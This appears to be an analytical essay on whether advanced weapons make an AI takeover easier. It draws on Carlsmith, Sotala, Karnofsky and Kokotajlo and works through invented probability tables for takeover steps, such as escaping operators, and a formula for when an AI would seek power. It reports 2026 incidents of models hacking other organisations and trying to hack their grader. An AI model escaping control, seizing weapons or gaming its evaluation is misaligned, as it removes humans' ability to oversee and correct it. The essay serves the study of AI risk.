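# How advanced weapons could make an AI takeover easier

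## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI takeover is a process in which AI systems gain control over human society against human wishes, whether or not people die in it. It can happen without a war. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) describes a scenario in which companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems, until the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them for anyone to turn back. The worry is about as old as the computer. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than ten years later.

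A narrower claim is that advanced weapons would make an AI takeover easier. It mainly concerns biological weapons, AI-enabled hacking, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

An AI system is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. For example, developers who want a model to be honest might penalise it each time they catch it lying, but the model may learn only to avoid the lies that people would detect. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives this example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action that humans did not intend to give. In a small case Carlsmith describes, a system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory notices and shuts it down. A misaligned system need not seek power. If it doesn't,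 Carlsmith argues, it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in.

Carlsmith has in mind systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, or that behave enough like this for the description to predict what they do. Saying that such a system "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings.

### Two claims in one

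An attempt at takeover requires both ability and a reason to try. Call the lowest level of ability at which an attempt would have a realistic chance of success the capability threshold. Call the strength with which an AI must want what a takeover would bring, before an attempt is its best option, the motivation threshold. The claim about weapons then splits in two:

1. Weapons lower the capability threshold. A system that could not outmatch humanity in general might still succeed if it had one sufficiently destructive technology (Sotala calls the abilities that would be enough "crucial capabilities").
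2. Weapons lower the motivation threshold. A system with only a mild interest in power, which would otherwise go on cooperating, might find an attempt worthwhile because a weapon makes success likelier, faster or cheaper.

An advanced weapon could lower both the ability an AI system needs to take over and how strongly it must want to before it tries. These two effects will often occur together, because a weapon that improves a system's odds of success also makes an attempt more worthwhile, so a weaker desire is enough to prompt one. But either effect can occur without the other.

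A weapon could bring takeover within reach of a weaker system without giving it more reason to try, if using the weapon would wreck the power grids, factories and human labour that the system's own aims depend on. Carlsmith considers a different case, in which developers remove a system's tendency to harm people directly but leave it misaligned in other respects. A weapon that improved the odds of takeover would not make such a system any more likely to attempt it.

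The opposite case follows from a point Sotala makes about rivalry. If two AI systems could each take over given enough preparation, the one that waits risks losing to the other, so each has a reason to move early, even at poor odds. A rival's weapon could strengthen that reason by making it riskier to wait. A weaker motive would then be enough for a system to act, even though neither system has become any more likely to defeat humanity.

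The two halves of the claim, that an AI could use advanced weapons to take over and that it would choose to, need separate evidence. A test of how well a model solves biology problems doesn't show whether any model would choose to use the answers against people, and a model's good behaviour in a test that tempts it to misbehave doesn't show what it could do. The claim also assumes that some capable systems will be misaligned, since access to a weapon wouldn't by itself make an AI want to take over.

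### How an AI could come to have a weapon's power

There are three routes, and they run into different obstacles.

An AI could help develop the weapon. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote in 2025 that recent AI progress could "transform the design of synthetic pathogens", as reported in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). But Carlsmith points out that new technology can also require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide.

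People could also put an AI in charge of a weapon. Sotala points out that an AI's makers may release it voluntarily, whereas much of the older literature pictured it breaking out of confinement. He lists competitive pressure, criminal purposes, ethical conviction, confidence in the system's safety and desperation as possible reasons. Competition and confidence seem most likely to influence an army. Even an AI that officially only gave advice could be in control if its advice had always been right and nobody dared to overrule it. This route requires the least intelligence from the AI because, as Sotala notes, whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

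Finally, an AI could seize control of weapons that others built and operate, most obviously by hacking. Carlsmith argues that success would depend on the AI's skill relative to the cybersecurity of the time, not on its absolute skill.

RAND's finding on nuclear weapons shows why the routes are worth considering separately. The researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about nuclear use, because command and control has strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states built AI models into the decision chain, or if models gained unauthorised access. States could therefore weaken this obstacle by changing how they control the weapons, even if models became no more capable.

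Of the three technologies, biological weapons are mainly a concern because an AI could develop them, and autonomous weapons because people could give an AI control of them or it could take control itself. Hacking is harder to classify because an AI could use it both to attack directly and to capture other weapons.

### Takeover by an AI and misuse by people

Much of the published evidence on AI and weapons concerns misuse by people. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin distinguishes misuse from takeover by whose decisions cause the catastrophe. In misuse, humans decide to do harm and the AI serves them, whereas in a takeover a power-seeking, misaligned AI acts against its operators. Martin ranks AI-enhanced bioweapons and cyberattacks as the nearest-term dangers because much of the work is software, the potential damage is high and the barriers to acquiring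 them are falling. Autonomous drones and automated command come later. The ranking rests on Martin's judgement rather than on measurement.

A model that can guide a malicious user through a hard technical problem can, in principle, apply the same knowledge to an aim of its own. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* includes an argument that further connects the two risks. Large projects have always needed many willing people, and few people are willing to help with mass destruction. If AI can do the work with very little human labour, this protection weakens as much against an AI with no human accomplices as against a terrorist group. AI Impacts fairly objects that the argument doesn't show how big this effect is.

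Evidence about misuse applies only partly to a takeover by an AI acting alone. Researchers usually measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI's help than without it. In such studies, people do the physical work, provide the workspace and keep the effort going. RAND's account of a biological attack likewise had humans overseeing it and carrying it out. An AI acting alone would need substitutes for all of this. The remedies also differ, because refusing a user's dangerous request helps little when the dangerous aim is the model's own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) links misuse to the safeguards that developers build and test. He links loss of control to how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. (Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the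 AI model Claude.)

### How much advantage is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala thought this test of danger was too strict and added a lower one, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that attacked too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and was then defeated would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

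Weapons are made to destroy, but according to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, since a ruler may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. The entry also notes that the advantage is relative, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

How much offensive capability an AI would need to pose a major risk depends largely on the world's defences, a point Sotala makes about biology. None of the three technologies therefore has a fixed capability threshold. The offence-defence balance of a technology compares the resources needed to attack with it and to protect against it. AI may shift this balance in either direction because, as AI Impacts observes, cheap mental labour should also speed up protective work.

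### Where the claim fits in the wider argument

Carlsmith's report sets out the general case for existential risk from power-seeking AI as six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, engineering or strategy, and that can plan and understand what power over humans would bring them. (2) There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (3) It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. (5) Some of this power-seeking grows until it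 permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (6) That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises hold at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022, and called the original figure highly unstable and subjective.

The weapons claim bears mainly on premises 4 and 5. If weapons lower the motivation threshold, more systems will encounter situations where seeking power looks worthwhile, which supports premise 4. The safe systems of premise 3 also become harder to build, since they have to resist a stronger incentive. If weapons lower the capability threshold, more attempts to seek power will reach the scale premise 5 describes. The claim also affects premise 1 somewhat, because Carlsmith allows that the tasks which confer power change as technology does. It barely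 affects premise 2, though armies are among the buyers of AI systems, and it doesn't affect premise 6.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so the overall probability is the product of the six, and doubling any one of them while the rest stay fixed doubles the total. The claim is therefore potentially important, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Carlsmith lists biological weapons, weaponised drones and hacking among the possible mechanisms, but says an AI's main route to power could instead be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. He also thinks human efforts at correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe.

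### The debate of September 2026

These questions drew wide public attention in the late summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta described a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, ABC News reported. On 8 September, Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," wrote one of them, Jacob Coxon, in a post quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

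Four days later, the head of the company published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei argued that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. In the terms used above, this is a warning about ability, because it assumes that capability grows while misalignment stays the same. He offered it as a worry, not a measured result, and the period he named begins only in March 2027. He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models, starting with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones.

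Several rivals agreed, according to the responses collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that slower progress would be well worth the drawbacks. Altman had already called for an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia replied that market forces make new laws unnecessary.

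In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely. He objected to the warning coming from Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether an industry in that position should be allowed to police itself. His objection is a reason to check the company's warnings against other evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

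Axios reported that Musk put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, Amodei at 10–25% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, though Hinton said that anyone giving such figures was "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thought such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but that judgement predates the summer's incidents.

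Most of these exchanges concerned how fast to build and who should decide. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, criticized the scenarios themselves. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that they were "sci-fi" and that the leading companies liked them because they helped with recruiting. In posts quoted in the same report, Coxon, who had by then resigned from Anthropic, conceded that he had not yet explained well how such a catastrophe would happen and that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

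## How weapons could reduce the ability an AI needs

Any single story about an AI takeover is easy to doubt, because every added detail makes it less likely. With this complaint in mind, Sotala looked in his 2018 analysis for several possible paths, any one of which would end badly. This led him to ask how much ability an AI would need.

### Enough ability for the harm

The familiar argument is that an AI could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in practically every field, and that a superintelligent AI could take over the world. Sotala takes this argument seriously but thinks it covers too few cases. In his view, superintelligence matters here only because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires, so an AI that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be just as worrying. Some critics dismiss superintelligence because intelligence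 has many separate dimensions. Sotala replies that an AI would only have to excel on the ones that matter for the harm. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that the crucial abilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, and full superintelligence.

Sotala's "major strategic advantage" also requires only the power to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people, not world domination. According to the chapter's Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), an AI could gain this power if its offensive abilities in some crucial field were enough to defeat existing defences.

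Sotala names three such fields: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, which means persuading enough people (perhaps just one head of state) to do what the AI wants. Ability in one field can help an AI gain ability in another. For example, a persuasive AI could find collaborators with the skills it lacks. Social manipulation isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so weapons are only some of the shortcuts Sotala describes.

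Sotala cites weapons people have already built as evidence that mass destruction takes no superhuman skill. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, and the Soviet Union ran an extensive biological weapons programme. He credits the values of people in key positions, rather than technical difficulty, with preventing disaster so far. His evidence that hacking could kill ten million people is weaker. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, but when he wrote, he knew of no cyberattack that had directly caused deaths.

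The stronger the world's defences are, the more ability an AI needs to take over. Sotala warns that some defences might stop an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions of people.

Ordinary human intelligence was enough to create arsenals capable of mass killing, but states built them over many years with very large workforces. A single AI with the skills of one good engineer could hardly do the same.

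### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers whether AIs would win if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they would attack. He assumes that people keep building AIs with human-like skill at research and planning, and that these AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because there could be enough copies of them to outnumber people.

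Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, and the argument relies on this difference. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and can do any intellectual task that a remote worker could do. He also assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training would then take as much computation as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow,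 since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power training takes compared with running a copy. If a copy took ten times as much computing power to run, which is Cotra's central estimate, and nothing else changed, the number would fall to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions together would give more copies than his own, because training would also take far more computing power.

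For a comparison with real hardware, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model was generating about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Dividing this by the number of tokens a person thinks through in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number GPT-5 used on software tasks that would fill a person's working day gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also mentioned an older method, based on the computing power of the human brain, which gives only about 100,000.

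Karnofsky's number is at the very top of Epoch AI's range, though he was describing the computers of 2036. The bigger difference is that Epoch AI counted workers only for the tasks that AI could already perform. It stressed that people could still do many tasks that AI could not, however much computing power it used, while Karnofsky assumes that AI can do those tasks too. However, Karnofsky's AIs could also rent computing power beyond their developer's own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

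*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a detailed critique of Karnofsky's essay, objects that nobody would know what to do with so many workers, and gives the example of a manager at a trading firm who suddenly receives a million new staff. Turning research into physical products would also take rounds of design, manufacture and testing that more thinkers can't always speed up. At 2021 prices, a training run of the size Karnofsky assumes would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The critique predicts that governments would pay for it and that rivalry between the United States and China would determine how they used the result, perhaps for military research. It still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible because, in its view, a takeover would need far fewer than hundreds of millions of copies.

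Dario Amodei has since described a scenario in which AIs have both numbers and superior skill. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him asking readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" of 50 million people appearing in about 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes AI systems that would each be more skilled than the most capable humans. They would have no bodies, but could control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Like Karnofsky's premise, this scenario is an assumption to reason from rather than a measurement.

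In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs first need somewhere to operate where people can't shut them down. They could then build ordinary military equipment in overwhelming amounts, gain enough control over the world's computers to disable most other people's equipment, develop extremely powerful weapons, or do some of each. Since these are alternatives, an AI population too small to win a conventional war might be large enough if it had a sufficiently destructive weapon, which is one way weapons could lower the capability threshold.

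Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs working together as much as on their numbers. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. He answers that this balance of power doesn't protect people if the AIs side with one another against them. If the AIs don't, the objection stands, and an AI acting alone would need some other advantage to overpower the rest.

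### When it is too late to intervene

People would resist an attempted takeover. They could shut down data centres, and governments could pass emergency laws or seize a company's computers. Whether an AI can take over therefore depends partly on how much time and freedom people have to respond.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed defining an AI as "takeover-capable" once plausible interventions on known human institutions, carried out within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI could meet this definition either by being able to take over by itself even if people intervene, or by enabling a group of humans to seize power so quickly that they could then resist any intervention. The second case would be misuse, as the previous section used the term. An AI running secretly inside the company that made it would not qualify if outsiders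 could still defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security.

Greenblatt counts a delay as successful prevention, so an AI that governments could delay but not stop would not meet his definition. The word "plausible" also leaves room for disagreement about what governments would do. Still, under this definition a weapon could lower the capability threshold without winning a war, either by working faster than institutions can react or by making intervention too dangerous. Karnofsky mentions that people might hesitate to attack AIs with enough destructive power, much as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today.

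No one can say at what level of capability an AI takeover becomes possible, as Otto (2026) admits in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. Two campaign groups launched the site in January 2026 to track AI progress on nine dangerous capabilities, including acquiring weapons. The top of one of its scales was at first set at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, objected that his group used 40 hours, and the scale was changed within a week. Kwa described the 40 hours as an initial guess at a warning threshold and said he didn't know the exact reasoning behind it.

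### A worked example

The arithmetic below uses invented steps and numbers to show how a weapon could matter and where its effect would stop. Suppose a takeover requires four steps, and each number is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Without the weapon | With the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Escape the operators' control | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2. Gather resources and helpers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
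| 3. Overcome armed resistance | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4. Keep control afterwards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Without the weapon, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. With it, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, or one in 25. The weapon improves only the AI's chance of overcoming resistance, but this raises its overall chance eightfold. To match that without the weapon, the AI would have to, for example, double its chances on all three of the other steps, which would mean never failing at the second or the fourth. If a "realistic chance" meant one in 50, the weapon alone would be enough to move this AI past the capability threshold.

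Once an AI has such a weapon, the other steps limit its chance of success. A perfect weapon, which would make the third step certain, would raise that chance only from 0.04 to 0.05. Doubling the chance of escape would raise it to 0.08. The AI's developers and the authorities could therefore reduce the chance of a takeover more by preventing escape than a better weapon could increase it.

Multiplying the chances is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and the steps don't have to be independent. The example's doubtful assumptions are that all four steps are necessary and that the AI makes only one attempt, by one route. If a second, independent route had a 0.005 chance of success, the chance that at least one of the two worked would be 1 − (0.96 × 0.995), or about 0.045. Sotala's "A or B or C" has this form, and with many routes the total could be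 well above the chance of any one.

The example also assumes that the weapon changes only the third step. In practice, trying to get the weapon might attract attention and make escape less likely. If the chance of escape fell from 0.2 to 0.025, the weapon's advantage would disappear. A weapon that wrecked the industry an AI relied on would also make the fourth step harder. But a weapon could make other steps easier if the threat of it persuaded people to cooperate.

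Finally, the table assumes that the AI already has the weapon. Let *q* be the chance that it obtains the weapon, and suppose that it can carry on as before if it fails. Its chance of success is then 0.04*q* + 0.005(1 − *q*), or 0.005 + 0.035*q*. When *q* is 0.1, this is 0.0085, which is 70% higher than the 0.005 chance without the weapon. When *q* is 0.01, the increase is only 7%. If a failed attempt to get the weapon would expose the AI and end its chance of a takeover, trying improves its odds only when *q* is above 0.125.

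### Would the AI already be too capable for weapons to matter?

An obvious objection is that the claim is circular. An AI that could create a world-changing weapon would have to be an outstanding scientist and planner, able to organise a large project in secret. Such an AI could probably take over in some other way. The weapon would then not reduce the ability an AI needs, since any AI able to obtain it would already be capable enough without it. In terms of the example, *q* is close to zero for every AI that isn't already dangerous enough without the weapon.

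The objection is right that a weapon lowers the ability an AI needs to take over only if obtaining the weapon and carrying out the rest of the plan with it takes less ability than taking over without it. The question is whether any weapon meets that condition.

Existing weapons are the clearest candidates because an AI wouldn't have to invent them. An army that put an AI in charge of its weapons would raise *q* to 1 without making the AI any smarter. Seizing weapons, however, could take a great deal of skill, and the objection may well hold for well-guarded ones such as nuclear arms.

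Specialised tools weaken the objection further. A person can use a calculator without being able to do the sums, and an AI could likewise rely on software or a narrower AI system for technical work beyond its own abilities. Amodei notes that it could also operate equipment that people had built for other purposes. As Sotala points out, crucial capabilities could appear in narrow AI, so a tool might have the necessary skill long before any general system did. But somebody still has to choose the tool, judge its output and turn a design into a working object. If the objection is right about how much general ability that takes, the tool would do little to reduce the ability an AI needs.

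AI abilities are also uneven. The objection depends on ability being a single scale, with weapon-building and everything else a takeover needs near the top. Epoch AI counted digital workers separately from the tasks they could do because humans and AIs have different skill profiles. A system could be better than any human at some branch of science or at finding flaws in software, but poor at managing people or keeping a secret for months. A weapon could give such a system force that it lacked the skills to gain in other ways.

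Uneven abilities can also favour the defenders. A system that excels at designing weapons would still have to complete the other steps of a takeover, where poor planning or concealment would hurt it. For example, it would have no chance of taking over if it could not escape its operators.

The objection therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. It still largely applies if an AI has to design, build and use a new weapon without human help, but it is weakest where people have already built the weapon and connected an AI to it.

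### The conquistadors as precedents

Small forces with somewhat better weapons have sometimes defeated much larger ones. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue against what he considers a simplistic model of conquest. On that model, an AI that started in a laboratory with little money would need a "god-like" advantage to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

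His examples are Hernán Cortés, who invaded the Aztec Empire in 1519; Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas in the 1530s; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between about 1506 and 1513. All three started with tiny forces compared with the powers they fought. Their equipment was better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

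Kokotajlo explains the success of conquerors such as Cortés as a diplomatic process. Winning a battle persuades some of the locals to join the conqueror, and they help him win the next one, so he never has to face everyone at once. Kokotajlo says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army even while he was still fighting the Aztecs. An AI with a modest advantage might gain power in the same way, through a succession of human allies.

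The best-known objection is disease. Smallpox and other Old World illnesses killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, and on one reading they were the main reason the conquests succeeded. If so, Cortés and Pizarro are poor evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, because they had a devastating one that they neither created nor controlled. Even if nine-tenths of the population had died, the survivors would have heavily outnumbered the invaders, but an epidemic on that scale also destroys chains of command, so a headcount understates the damage. Disease can't explain Afonso's success in Asia, where he had no such help. But he is a weaker example in another way, because he captured ports and trade routes rather than a great inland empire.

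In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant pointed out that many of the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. For them, the war was partly a revolt against the Aztecs, with the Spaniards as useful partners. The invaders then governed through local elites and existing systems of tribute, and took a very long time to gain direct control. Much of this fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest by diplomacy. But it also means that a conqueror's chances depend heavily on how divided his opponents are, and that better weapons may achieve little against a united society.

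The written record makes it hard to say how much each factor contributed. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish accounts present the invasion as a just war and portray the native population as childlike. Writers trying to justify the invasion could easily have exaggerated their own cunning and played down what their allies did.

We also can't tell from three victories how often such attempts succeed. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end, he said, and Cortés's men were almost wiped out several times. He didn't know how many similar ventures had failed elsewhere. The three victories show that a small force can defeat a vastly larger one without overwhelming superiority, but we can't use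 them to derive a probability for the table above.

Kokotajlo thinks that better arms and armour made the conquests possible, and that improved versions of familiar equipment could give an AI's side a large military advantage today. But he expects that a real AI takeover "would mostly not be military". If conquest works as he describes, a weapon helps most in the early battles that win allies, and an AI that couldn't attract allies would need a much more powerful weapon.

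The participants disagreed about how far such growth could go. One suggested that once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer, because each victory provides resources for the next. Another asked why, in that case, nobody had ever conquered the whole world. Large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people, and the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, broke up within a generation. Distance and language barriers were probably major reasons. Copies of the same AI model could communicate far more easily, but they would still have to agree on their goals.

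## How weapons could reduce the motive an AI needs

An AI with a realistic chance of taking over might still prefer not to try, even though power would help it with almost any aim. Money is similarly useful to people, but few of them rob banks. Whether an attempt makes sense depends on what else the AI cares about and how well it can do by behaving as people intend.

Carlsmith sorted through these considerations in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He thought writers on AI risk, himself included, had moved too quickly from the fact that power is useful to the conclusion that an AI would try to seize it.

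### The employee who considers stealing

Carlsmith's account again concerns AIs that make and carry out plans, have noticed that they could go rogue (his term for seeking power), and care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build such AIs, or something close, because a good artificial employee would need most of the same qualities. He is much less sure that going rogue would be in their interests.

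To show what that depends on, Carlsmith describes an employee who is thinking about hacking into her company's payment system. Her alternative is to keep doing her job, and he uses "satisfaction" to mean how content she is with that. She puts her chance of getting away with the theft at about half. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but will have to live abroad under a false identity, and her "ambition" is how much she wants that outcome. Her "inhibition" is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would require. Her "failure aversion" is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt. Some failures, such as not getting into the system, would do her little harm, but others would end with her arrest.

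A company can make theft less attractive to its staff by paying them better or securing its payment system, and it also benefits if they were raised not to steal. An AI's developers have similar options. A weapon would undermine these options mainly by raising the AI's chance of success.

### How much ambition is enough

The formula below is a simplification of Carlsmith's account. It isn't his, and it uses invented numbers. Let *p* be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let *A*, *I*, *F* and *S* be its ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction, all on one scale. If the AI weighs each outcome by its probability, an attempt is worthwhile when

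*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

The left side is the average result of trying, and the right side is the result of behaving well. Rearranging gives the ambition that the AI needs before it will try, which is its motivation threshold:

*A* > *I* + [*S* + (1 − *p*)*F*] / *p*

Suppose that *S* is 10, *F* is 40 and *I* is 20.

| Chance of success | Ambition needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,980 |
| 0.1 | 480 |
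| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.9 | about 36 |
| 1 | 30 |

An AI with an ambition of 100 would behave well if a takeover had a one in ten chance of success, but would attempt it if the chance were one in two. A weapon that improves the odds could therefore make a cooperative AI dangerous without changing what it wants.

The threshold falls so steeply because success has to make up for the losses from failure, and better odds mean fewer failures for each success. An AI that fails loses the 10 it would have had by behaving well and suffers a further 40, so it ends up 50 worse off. Each success has to make up for nine such losses when the chance of success is one in ten, but only one at even odds. The invented weapon in the previous section, which raised the chance of takeover from one in 200 to one in 25, would lower the threshold from 9,980 to 1,230.

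No weapon can lower the threshold below 30 in this example. Even when success is certain, the prize has to outweigh both the AI's dislike of the means and the satisfaction it gives up.

AIs that would gain very little from a takeover are hard to tempt into one. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has done so. In an earlier version of his essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith pointed out that this makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Suppose the AI is already 99% sure of its paperclip, a takeover would make it completely sure, and a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip. It would then need a better than 99% chance of success, so a weapon that gave it a 50% chance would not give it a reason to try.

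The formula leaves out a lot. Carlsmith assumes only that AIs give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that they strictly calculate expected values. An AI would also act on its own estimate of its chance of success, so an overconfident AI could attempt a takeover that was bound to fail. If an AI treats a rule against killing as absolute, no finite number can represent its inhibition, and no prize would be large enough to outweigh it.

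### When a weapon raises the threshold

So far we have assumed that the weapon changes only the odds of success. It would probably change the other terms too, and several of those changes would make an attempt less attractive.

Using a weapon would most obviously affect the AI's inhibition, *I*. An AI that has few qualms about copying itself to another computer might strongly dislike killing large numbers of people. If using the weapon raises *I* from 20 to 500, the threshold at even odds is 560, higher than the 480 the AI would need without the weapon at a one-in-ten chance. With these numbers, the weapon lowers the threshold only if *I* stays below 420 when the AI uses it.

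This may still understate the effect, because the formula includes the inhibition only when the attempt succeeds. An AI could use a weapon and still lose, and Carlsmith notes that a failed attempt can also involve breaking the AI's own rules. If the inhibition applies in full whether the attempt succeeds or fails, the threshold at even odds is 100 with the lower inhibition and 1,060 with the higher one.

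According to older arguments about superintelligent AI, an AI with many easy ways to take over could pick one that didn't violate its inhibitions, or that fell just outside its definition of what it must not do. Carlsmith thinks this argument is much weaker for an AI with only a few routes to power, since training might block those few. A weapon of mass killing adds one route, but using it would violate perhaps the most obvious prohibition that developers would try to instil. An AI may be far less inhibited about hacking, because hacking need not hurt anyone directly.

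Using a weapon may also make taking over worth less to the AI. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy one in a nuclear attack to rule it. Someone with no objection to killing might want the first kingdom but not the second. In the example above, where the threshold is 80 at even odds, an AI that valued control of an intact world at 100 would make the attempt, but not if the weapon did enough damage to halve that value. Having to share control with other AIs that had different aims would also reduce its value.

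People would probably respond more severely to an AI they caught preparing an attack than to one they caught copying its own files. If that raised *F* from 40 to 200, the threshold at even odds would be 240, three times what it was but still half of the 480 needed without the weapon. Fear of punishment alone therefore wouldn't cancel the weapon's effect here.

### Would an AI have that much ambition?

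The formula gives only the ambition an AI would need, so a weapon's effect also depends on how much ambition AIs have. A weapon that lowers the threshold from 480 to 80 changes the behaviour only of AIs whose ambition lies between those numbers. If most AIs had almost no interest in ruling the world, and the rest wanted it enough to try at terrible odds, the weapon would have little effect on how many tried. Nobody has measured how ambition is distributed among AIs, and philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything useful about it from theory.

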